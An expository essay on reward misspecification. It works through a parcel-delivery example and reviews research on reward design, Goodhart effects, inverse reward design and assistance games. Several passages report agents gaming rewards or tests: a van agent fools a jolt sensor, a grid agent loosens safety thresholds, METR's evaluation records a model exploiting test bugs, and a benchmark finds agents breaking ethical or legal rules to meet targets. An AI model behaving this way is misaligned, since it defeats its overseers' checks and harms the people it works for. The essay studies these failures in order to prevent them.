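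Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Researchers also have a reason to penalize collisions lightly, because an untrained agent facing a heavy penalty might learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the driving improves, so the final objective isn't lenient.

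The parcel's reward function, minus one per minute and minus 100 for a breakage, fails a similar check. If the agent can end the task without leaving the depot, it scores 0, which is higher than the town road's −48. To avoid this, the designer has to add a reward for delivery or keep subtracting one per minute until the parcel arrives. The objective therefore depends on when the task counts as finished, as well as on the numbers the sender agreed to.

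Designers who work by trial and error write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. In computational experiments, Booth and colleagues confirmed that the resulting reward function can be overfitted to the learning algorithm and settings used during the adjustments, so it may not suit others. They also found signs of overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions that imitated the experts' usual work.

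The experts also made a more basic mistake by judging how good each action was in each state, although the agent maximises total reward over the whole task. A designer who thinks this way might give one point for every minute the parcel is intact, since an intact parcel is good at any moment. The town road then earns more than the motorway even on a dry day, 45 points against 30, and driving around the block all afternoon earns more still.

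Knox and colleagues accept adjusting a reward after watching the agent if the change is to shaping terms that the designer keeps separate, or if the behaviour teaches the designer something new about what the task is for. For example, a sender who sees the van leave a parcel under a hedge may add an outcome to the list. It is a problem when the designer changes the weight on breakage because the current agent learns better that way, since the sender's view of broken porcelain hasn't changed.

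### Choosing which variables to reward

Shi and Knox want to replace trial and error with a procedure. After the designer has worked out the fundamental objectives and found measurable variables for them, the second step selects which variables go into the reward. The designer draws a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first causes the second, gives each variable a cost (for measuring it, for example) and marks the variables that the reward has to account for. A parcel version might look like this, with invented costs:

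| Variable | Direct causes | Cost | Must be accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving speed | None | 1 | No |
| Road surface | None | 2 | No |
| Jolts | Speed, surface | 4 | No |
| Trip duration | Speed | 3 | Yes |
| Parcel's condition | Jolts | 10 | Yes |

A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Selecting duration and condition costs 13, and selecting duration and jolts costs 7. The lowest-cost choice is speed and road surface, at 3. Together they cover jolts, which covers the parcel's condition, and speed covers duration.

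With dozens of variables, there are too many combinations to check by hand. Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers the required variables exactly when it blocks every path that leads to them from a variable without causes. The task is therefore a minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even in large networks. Each variable acts as a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and each arrow as a pipe with unlimited capacity. In the parcel graph, water enters through the variables "speed" and "road surface" and leaves through "duration" and "condition". The minimum cut is the set of pipes with the lowest total capacity that stops the water when cut, and that total equals the largest possible flow. Here it is 3 units, one through speed and two through road surface.

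The rule makes some sense, because speed and surface determine whether the parcel breaks if the graph contains every cause and the effects follow from them in a fixed way. But the method's third step multiplies each selected variable by a weight and adds the results, while a breakage requires both speed and ice. This linear reward penalizes speed equally on dry and icy roads, and its term for road surface is the same whichever route the agent takes. Even an agent that can see the road will therefore choose the same route every day. The best it can do is take the town road, with an expected utility of 0.86, whereas switching between the roads would give 0.94.

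A worse problem arises when the agent can affect the outcome in ways that the graph leaves out. Suppose the designer selects duration and jolts, and measures jolts with a sensor on the floor of the van. The agent can save a minute by throwing the box over the recipient's gate. The porcelain breaks, but the reward goes up because the sensor records no jolt and the trip is shorter. The graph can also leave out helpful actions. An agent rewarded for low speed and a dry surface has no reason to pad the box, although padding would make the motorway safe.

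Rewarding causes is therefore no longer a substitute for rewarding the outcome once the agent can break the link between them. Adding an arrow from handling to condition would reveal the problem with throwing, because handling would then be a cause that the reward doesn't cover. But the designer would first have to think of throwing, along with everything else a capable agent might try. DeepMind (2020) calls it specification gaming when agents exploit such loopholes at the expense of the intended outcome. If the designer instead rewards the condition of the porcelain when the recipient opens the box, they don't have to list the ways to break it.

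Shi and Knox argue that their method reduces this kind of gaming because it bases rewards on elicited objectives and not on intermediate behaviour. The first step does that, but the second can undo it, as when the lowest-cost cover for the parcel is driving speed. Using speed also fits poorly with the advice to measure outcomes and not methods, which Knox helped to write. The designer can avoid this through the costs, which Shi and Knox allow to reflect a variable's quality as well as the expense of measuring it. If the designer raises the cost of speed, surface and jolts to 20 each because they are poor guides to the outcome, the lowest-cost cover becomes duration and condition.

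### Fitting the weights with preference queries

The third step sets the weights by asking the person which of two hypothetical outcomes they prefer. In the parcel example, the reward falls by 1 for each minute and by c for a breakage, where c is the unknown weight. With a 20 per cent chance of ice, as before, the town road has the higher expected reward if c is greater than 70.

The designer can now ask the sender to choose between an intact parcel in 100 minutes and a broken one in 30. The first scores −100 and the second −30 − c. If the sender prefers the first, c must be above 70, and the agent should take the town road. This one answer determines the route, although neither result appears in the consequence table. By inventing the results, the designer can test whether c is above 70, whereas a comparison of two recorded trips might reveal little about c.

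In general, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line (or, with more variables, a flat surface) through the middle of those still possible. If c could be anything from 0 to 200, eight such questions would narrow it to a range of less than one minute. With n variables, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the initial range of weights, divided by the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in precision requires a fixed number of extra questions per variable.

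This efficiency depends on the linear form, which can't reflect that the sender minds the second 15 minutes of delay more than the first. If the designer matches the sender's utilities for 30 minutes, 60 minutes and a broken parcel, the 45-minute delivery gets 0.85 instead of the sender's 0.9, and a breakage counts as 80 minutes. At the original 20 per cent chance of ice, the agent still takes the town road. When the chance is between 12.5 and about 17.6 per cent, it takes the motorway, although the sender would prefer the town road.

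The error can be larger if the question involves long delays. Suppose the sender's dislike of waiting keeps growing, so that the next two quarter-hours lower the utility by 0.3 and 0.4. An intact parcel in 90 minutes is then worth no more than a broken one, and in 100 minutes it is worth less. The sender would choose "broken in 30", the method would put c below 70, and the agent would take the motorway. That is the wrong road by the sender's utilities, which give the motorway 0.80 and the other road 0.86.

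The designer could instead ask about delays that the agent will face. For example, the sender could choose between an intact parcel in 44 minutes and a 30-minute delivery with a one in five chance of breakage. This also tests whether c is above 70, and the sender's utilities give the right answer, with slightly more than 0.9 for the intact parcel and 0.8 for the risky delivery. The drawback is that people answer questions about chances less consistently. Another option is to keep the simple questions and add a variable for minutes beyond 45, in line with Shi and Knox's view that any curves belong in the variables, not the weights. But someone would first have to discover that the sender's dislike of delay isn't constant.

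The queries won't reveal a mistaken answer. Each question divides the weights that are still possible, so either answer leaves some of them possible and no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox consider this an advantage, and note that their method never asks the same question twice. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often contradicted themselves, and the method can't detect when a sender does so. If the sender's true c is 90 and a careless first answer puts it below 70, every later answer will push the estimate up towards 70 but never past it.

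Shi and Knox ran no user trial, so it's unclear how often people would make such a mistake or whether they find the invented comparisons easy to answer. Repeating one or two of the early questions at the end would take little time, and if an answer changed, the designer would at least know that the weight is in doubt.

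## What happens when the specified outcomes leave something out

The designer can check a doubtful weight by asking the sender again, but can't do this for an outcome that nobody mentioned, because it has no weight. An agent with an incomplete objective may still do useful work, at least for a while. Whether it eventually does harm depends on what it has to give up to keep raising its score.

### Raising the score at the expense of everything else

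*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only J of them (J < L). The person's utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function C, which limits what is possible. Once resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The model assumes little about how the agent behaves except that it keeps moving the world towards higher values of its objective.

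One example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, then shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

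| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score under the objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early changes help, because giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for a lot more revenue. Once all four amounts reach 5, further changes do harm, but the score keeps rising. The system ends in the last row whatever route it takes, because if any diversity remained, it could give some up and use the resources to raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there.

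The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem covers worlds where things can get much worse. It shows that optimising the objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level, however bad, whichever J attributes the designers chose, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough for the level in question. The first condition is also necessary. Without it, an agent could raise some incomplete objective as far as possible while true utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

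Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee the first one and are easier to check. Utility and the constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Every extra unit of an attribute must use up at least some fixed amount of resources. Finally, the utility gained per unit of resource must never rise as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. They call this last quantity the attribute's sensitivity:

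sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

A courier company that divides its effort between speed x and care y can satisfy all of these. Let zero be the normal level of each, let x + y be at most 0, and let utility be 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. The company starts out slow and careful, with x = −2 and y = 2, and gives its agent an objective that includes only speed. Utility rises from −2.25 to 0 as the agent brings both back to normal. As the agent keeps trading care for speed, utility falls to −2.25 when speed reaches 2, about −30 when speed reaches 5 and −1,022 when speed reaches 10. It falls because each extra unit of speed adds half as much utility as the one before, while each unit of care lost subtracts twice as much as the one before.

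The harm in the parcel example is limited, because the sender gives a broken parcel a utility of 0 and further damage can't lower it. Deliveries also end, whereas the theorem describes an agent that optimises the same objective indefinitely. A critic could therefore argue that real tasks can't go as badly as the theorem suggests. That argument is weaker for an agent that runs a company or a power grid, because the work has no natural stopping point and the objective might omit people's safety.

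### Holding the rest constant, or correcting the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use their model to suggest two remedies. One is an objective that refers to the full state of the world. The agent raises the listed attributes while keeping every other attribute at its current level, so any gain in its score is an equal gain in true utility. In the recommender example, the unlisted attributes, diversity and well-being, take up 98 of the 100 units of resource, and the two listed attributes take up the remaining 2. The system therefore does no harm but can't improve anything, and utility stays at 16. The agent also has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard, and note that early attempts limit how much the agent changes the world overall.

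The other remedy is to let the person inspect the results at regular intervals and keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. Inspection alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue before the first inspection. A person planning for the worst case should therefore switch it off immediately. To avoid this problem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only to the extent that this raises its score. With such an agent, if the objective lists the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, small enough steps are certain to raise true utility.

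In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two attributes to begin with. When all four amounts reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, utility is at its maximum of 20, and the designers should switch the system off.

Combining the remedies also works, and it doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment. The designers could let the system trade revenue against diversity while holding the other two attributes constant, which would turn 1 and 7 into 5 and 5. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would again bring utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least sensitive attributes in this way leads to the best possible state.

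Updating the objective works only if people notice what is getting worse before the agent has gone too far. It should therefore work better for a parcel left under a hedge, which the sender sees the same day, than for a slow decline in a community's well-being, which the designers left out because it is hard to measure. Updating also fails if the agent interferes with people's ability to change its objective. An agent that worked out some of the omissions for itself would need fewer corrections.

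### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy asked how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make its objective safe. In their setting, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the agent's proxy reward before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each course of action is to produce each outcome, and takes the one with the highest expected proxy reward. They call both rewards "consequentialist" because they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it.

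Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The best such behaviour has value V₀. An agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world to suit that reward. Its true reward has mean V̄ and standard deviation σ̄. They consider cases where V̄ and σ̄ are near zero and V₀ is much higher, so a competent agent with the wrong objective does worse on average than an incompetent one. A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

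Their main theorem states that an agent can stay at or above the threshold only if

I ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. The function d(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are, and in typical cases it grows with the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. For each outcome, consider the probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments; p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, any outcome the designer names is probably out of reach, so the objective has to include roughly 1/p fallbacks.

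Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns more reward when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a major blackout more likely. The designer could easily rule out this behaviour after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such possibilities to rule out in advance. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list of fallbacks might have millions or billions of entries.

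The bound is much smaller with less extreme inputs. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. The estimate in terabytes holds only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent.

The assumption most open to criticism is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they are, an agent that learns a parcel broken after 50 minutes is bad learns nothing about one broken after 51. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward. They argue that the bound stays just as large if the agent can reach either all of the outcomes in a group or none of them. This condition is also doubtful. No courier could reproduce one exact sequence of camera images on request, but a vast number of sequences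 show porcelain arriving intact within the hour, and a competent courier can nearly always bring about one of them. For such a group, p is close to 1, and the designer needs hardly any fallbacks. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

A critic could also deny that the objective stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues say that an agent should do better if it keeps learning what the designer wants, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They also note that developers usually deploy a model after training has stopped, so the deployed model isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave open whether it might behave as though it were.

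Their last theorem is more encouraging. However little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together do better than V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed behaviours are really better than others. The limit penalises the agent for moving far from uninformed behaviour. Similarly, developers sometimes keep a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

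### When the highest scores are mostly errors

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a trained model never quite maximises the objective its developers wrote, because it can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best version. The limited sample causes goal misgeneralisation. The written objective also differs from what the developers wanted. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

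Whether these gaps matter depends on how often they are extremely large. Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of its delivery agent, each in a van with a jolt sensor that scores it. The agents' true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scores are accurate to within 2 points, except in five vans where the sensor has come loose and adds 200 points. If the company picks at random from the 100 highest scores, it will probably get an excellent agent, because 95 of those scores are accurate. But if it picks from the top five, it will always get an agent whose sensor was loose, and that agent's true quality could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

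Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about this kind of selection. If extremely good results are more common than extremely large errors, choosing higher scores remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the correlation between score and true quality among the highest scorers falls to zero. It can then turn negative, so stronger selection makes the true result worse, in some cases without limit. Developers can't tell in advance which case they are in, because they can't measure the errors without a formula for what they want. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

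They concede that the results hold only for specific families of probability distributions. When nobody knows the distribution, they expect the harmful case, because an objective for a general-purpose system leaves many things unconstrained and so gives errors many ways to grow. A critic would deny that the harmful case should be expected. Their argument is plausible but unproven, and it applies less to a delivery task than to a system that does every kind of work. They also argue that optimisation would lead to a loss of control over AI systems. That step assumes that capable agents tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals, which some of the philosophers they cite dispute.

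Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly, but Maier and colleagues argue that training never produces one. An agent's shortfall limits optimisation in the way both papers recommend if the agent is simply less effective, but it gives no such protection if the agent is pursuing some other goal.

### Training language-model agents on results

Developers often train language-model agents by rewarding finished tasks. Where possible, a program checks the result, for example by testing whether the agent's code runs correctly or whether a database ends up in the right state. When no program can judge the result, another language model grades it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Either way, training rewards the agent only for what the program or rubric checks.

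*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses both kinds of check. Two agents with private information have to agree on a plan. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and only she knows whether she can attend. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't. At the end, each agent separately records the agreed plan. A program checks that the records match and satisfy both people's private conditions. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for instance that neither agent claimed authority it didn't have. The training reward is 0.8 for passing the program's check plus 0.2 for passing the model's.

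They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 384 practice conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. They also had a different language model rate from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal in each conversation, but did not use these ratings in training.

| Version of the model | Passed both checks | Average goal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 7.47 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 25.0% | 7.58 |
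| Kang and colleagues' method | 28.3% | 7.83 |
| Example conversations first, then their method | 31.7% | 7.29 |

Training on checked results made the agents better at reaching plans that worked. But a developer who looked only at the ratings would have preferred the original model to the last version, even though the last version passed the checks about 50 per cent more often. The study did not train any agent to raise its ratings, so it doesn't show how much worse such training would make the mismatch between ratings and checked results. The ranking of the training methods is also uncertain, since the main comparison used one training run for each. When both participants were copies of the trained model, the two methods in the middle rows scored 27.2 and 28.3 per cent, a difference well within the variation between repeats.

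### Rewarding steps instead of results

A reward at the end of a long conversation doesn't show which turns helped. Kang and colleagues' method therefore asks the agent after every turn which plan it would record, checks the answer, and moves some of the final reward to the turns that made the plan right. For example, a reward of 1 at the end of three turns might be split into 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. This is the potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced, so the total stays the same. The agent learns faster, but the reward still doesn't cover outcomes missing from the final checks.

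Rewarding the process changes the objective itself. The grader might mark each step of the agent's reasoning as right or wrong, or a person might approve or reject each action before seeing its outcome. If the parcel agent proposed throwing the box over the recipient's gate, an approver would refuse, even if the sender's list never mentioned throwing. Approval can therefore catch harms that nobody listed, as long as the approver recognises them.

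Step-by-step approval limits the agent to what its approver understands. Marklund and colleagues observe that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which is impossible when the designer has to judge each step. Step-by-step approval also brings back the problem of rewarding habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane. A reasonable compromise would be to reward results but require approval for actions that are hard to undo.

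Grading an agent's reasoning during training has its own drawback, because it would put pressure on the agent to conceal its intentions, and developers would then learn less from reading that reasoning. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, commended OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

### Scores that don't match the result

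METR's June 2026 evaluation of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how much a score can depend on what counts as success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended.

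| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and there were few to begin with. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

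An automatic scorer that counted every pass would therefore have given a time horizon more than 20 times as long as METR's standard method. If a developer used the same scorer in training, it would also reward the cheating. METR's results don't show where this model's tendency to cheat came from, and METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

Kang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tested 13 models on their coordination tasks. Of 2,806 conversations with a goal rating of at least 8 out of 10, 1,010 (36 per cent) failed at least one of the two checks. The rate ranged from 16.7 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 69.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A high rating did little to predict whether a conversation would pass both checks, because nine in ten conversations received one. The failure rate across all 3,120 conversations was only slightly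 higher, at 39.6 per cent.

The 1,010 failures all come from the same 60 scenarios, which every model faced in several versions. Some may have been caused by the tested model's partner. The partner was always Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the study, and a conversation failed if the partner recorded the wrong plan. The language model's check adds uncertainty too. Two human experts reviewed 48 conversations and agreed with the program on all of them, but with the language model on only 82 per cent. A second language model repeated the check on 240 conversations and passed 40 per cent of them, while the first had passed 30 per cent.

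Agents can also meet a target by breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 language models in 40 simulated workplace scenarios. Each scenario tied the agent's performance to a numerical target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. One version of each scenario instructed the agent to achieve the result, and the other only put pressure on it to do so. The models violated the constraints in between 0 and 62.8 per cent of cases, and most did so in at least a quarter. One model never violated them, which suggests that the violations are avoidable. These rates don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because the scenarios were built around a conflict.

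### What a fuller list would have prevented

A longer list would have helped the designers of the recommender, even if still incomplete. With one attribute in the objective, the system ends with a utility of 10. With two it reaches 14.1, with three 17.3 and with all four 20. If the attributes are equally important and share resources in the same way, optimising an objective that includes some fraction of them yields the square root of that fraction of the best possible utility. The doctoral students who chose a dissertation topic listed 44 per cent of their relevant objectives at first and 57 per cent after a second round. An agent that optimised those lists under the recommender's constraint would achieve 66 per cent of the maximum utility with the first list and 76 per cent with the longer one.

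That benefit disappears when omitted attributes can fall without limit. If the courier company cared about 100 attributes and listed 99, an agent that never stopped optimising could still reduce the last one until utility was as low as before. A more thorough interview might delay the harm, but the company would still need to correct the objective, limit the optimisation or protect whatever it had left out.

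Kang and colleagues' ratings measured how well the tested agent achieved its own goal, so they gave no direct weight to the other person's private conditions or to whether the two had understood the same plan. Anyone who asked Maya and Leo what they wanted would have noticed this part of the problem and added both criteria, which the program's check includes. But listing the right outcomes didn't make the agents capable of achieving them. After training on those checks, Qwen3-8B still failed on more than two thirds of the tasks.

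Elicitation would have done less to prevent the cheating METR found. A user who asks for software wants a program that works, and passing the tests is only evidence that it does. Asking why the tests matter would reveal that objective and might lead the developer to write better tests. But the task had already disallowed some of the strategies METR counted as cheating. Restating the rule as an outcome would add nothing if the agent already knows the rule and breaks it.

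The conflicts in Li's scenarios are partly trade-offs, which structured elicitation is supposed to draw out. An interviewer could ask a manager whether the sales target justifies breaking a privacy rule, and the agent's instructions could then state that the rule comes first. This would help an agent that was unsure which mattered more. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always kept to written constraints, but no performance target conflicted with those constraints. An agent that faces such a conflict may need training that penalises violations, as well as a clear statement of what the manager wants.

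## Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent could treat its stated objective as evidence about what the person wants. In the approaches described so far, the agent pursues whatever objective it receives, so someone has to get it right. Here, the agent would combine the objective with other evidence, such as where the designer tested it, what the person does next or a project's records. It would infer from "minimise minutes" that the sender dislikes delay, but would need other evidence to judge whether it may risk breaking the parcel.

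### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. A designer usually writes a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. For example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she tests it on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. A reward function that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot should consider it just as likely to be what she meant.

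Their formula gives the probability that w is the true set of weights when the designer has written the weights w̃:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·f̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the reward function. f̃ lists the average features, such as minutes and breakages, that result when the agent follows w̃ in the designer's test environment, so w·f̃ is the value of that behaviour if the designer really wants w. β measures how good the agent assumes the designer is at choosing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written. Dividing the exponential by Z(w) gives the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃.

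Suppose the parcel agent's designer wrote "minimise minutes" and tested the agent only on dry roads, where the motorway takes 30 minutes, the town road takes 45 and nothing breaks. For simplicity, assume the only alternative was "maximise minutes", each minute counts as one point and β is 0.2. A designer who dislikes delay would write "minimise minutes" with probability 0.95, and one who likes delay with probability 0.05. The reward function is therefore strong evidence, about 20 to 1, that the designer dislikes delay.

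It contains no evidence about breakages. The formula multiplies the cost of a breakage by the number of breakages in the tests, which is zero. A designer who cares deeply about porcelain would have written "minimise minutes" as readily as one who doesn't care at all. If the agent starts with equal probabilities that a breakage is as bad as 0, 50 or 100 minutes of delay, those probabilities stay the same. With a 20 per cent chance of ice, the expected scores are:

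| Cost of a breakage | Motorway | Town road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −34 | −48 |
| 50 | −44 | −48 |
| 100 | −54 | −48 |
| **Average** | −44 | −48 |
| **Worst case** | −54 | −48 |

An agent that maximises the average takes the motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty, because the agent would choose the same plan if it knew a breakage cost exactly 50. Their robot picks the plan with the best worst case, which here is the town road. If the agent can see the road surface, it can still take the motorway on dry days, when the cost of a breakage makes no difference.

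Asking the designer would be better than either rule. An agent that knew the cost would take the motorway if the cost was 0 or 50 and the town road if it was 100, and would score −42 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential but did not test them.

Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of the scale. If the agent scores each route by how much better it is than the motorway, the motorway always gets 0 and the town road gets −14, −4 or 6. The town road's worst case is now −14, below the motorway's 0, so the same cautious rule picks the motorway. In a preliminary comparison of reference points, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each plan with what the agent would have achieved in training. In the parcel example, that reference point is an intact delivery in 30 minutes, and the cautious agent again takes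 the town road.

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that followed the reward function literally. In one version, two sensors agreed about every terrain during training, but during testing one classed lava as grass and the other classed it as the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. It could also avoid lava without a lava detector, by working from raw sensor readings. It did much worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, because it then had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of raw readings, which is harder.

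These tests also simulated the designer, so they don't show how well the formula describes real designers' mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes the designer implicitly knows the true reward function. The research on preference reversals gives reason to doubt this assumption when a reward function must include a trade-off the designer has never considered.

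A cautious agent also avoids unfamiliar options that would be good. For example, it might reject a fast, smooth tram because no tram had appeared in training. Its choices also depend on its features. An agent that can predict breakages has a reason to prefer the icy town road to the icy motorway, but one that can tell only that ice is unfamiliar has the same reason to avoid both, and may not leave the depot at all.

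### Assistance games

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function that the designer has written. An assistance game also lets the agent learn from what the person does while they work together. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant has a reason to ask questions when the answers could change its plan. It gains nothing by tricking the person into approving bad work, because its reward depends on the person's actual goal.

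Researchers introduced such games in 2014 and 2016, but for years they studied only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Larger games are difficult because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have, which quickly becomes too much to compute, and because it needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game *Minecraft* that helps someone build a house without being shown which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person is following. A neural network predicts the design and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan.

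With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 27 per cent of the structure and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Human players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

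Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. Later in 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* extended assistance games to language-model agents, whose users describe their goals in words and change them as they go. In three test domains, agents that kept an explicit record of the user's goals followed the user's preferences better than agents that relied on the conversation alone. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still described the best strategies as intractable to compute during use, except in special cases.

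### When the person is wrong about what actions do

Both approaches assume that the person has a true reward function for the agent to discover. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that sometimes no single reward function can serve as the true one, because the person has false beliefs about what the agent's actions do.

In one example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person confuses which switch is which. Any reward function that makes the robot press the safe switch looks wrong to them, so they will accept only a reward function that makes it press the unsafe one.

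Mechergui and Sreedharan generalize this using two models of the task, the person's and the robot's. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states, such as never visiting the unsafe one. The person accepts a reward function if, in their own model, every plan they think the robot might choose meets all their expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one of the best plans in the robot's model breaks an expectation. They prove that in some tasks, every reward function the person would accept is misspecified.

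The proof depends on what the person can reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan assign rewards to actions in particular states, and the robot can't act once it reaches an end state, so the person can reward only pressing a switch. If the person could give one point for reaching the safe state, they would accept that reward function, and the robot, which knows how the switches work, would press the right one. The example is therefore a good argument for stating objectives as outcomes. Similarly, a sender who has confused two roads can name the wrong one, but the instruction "deliver it intact" would still be right.

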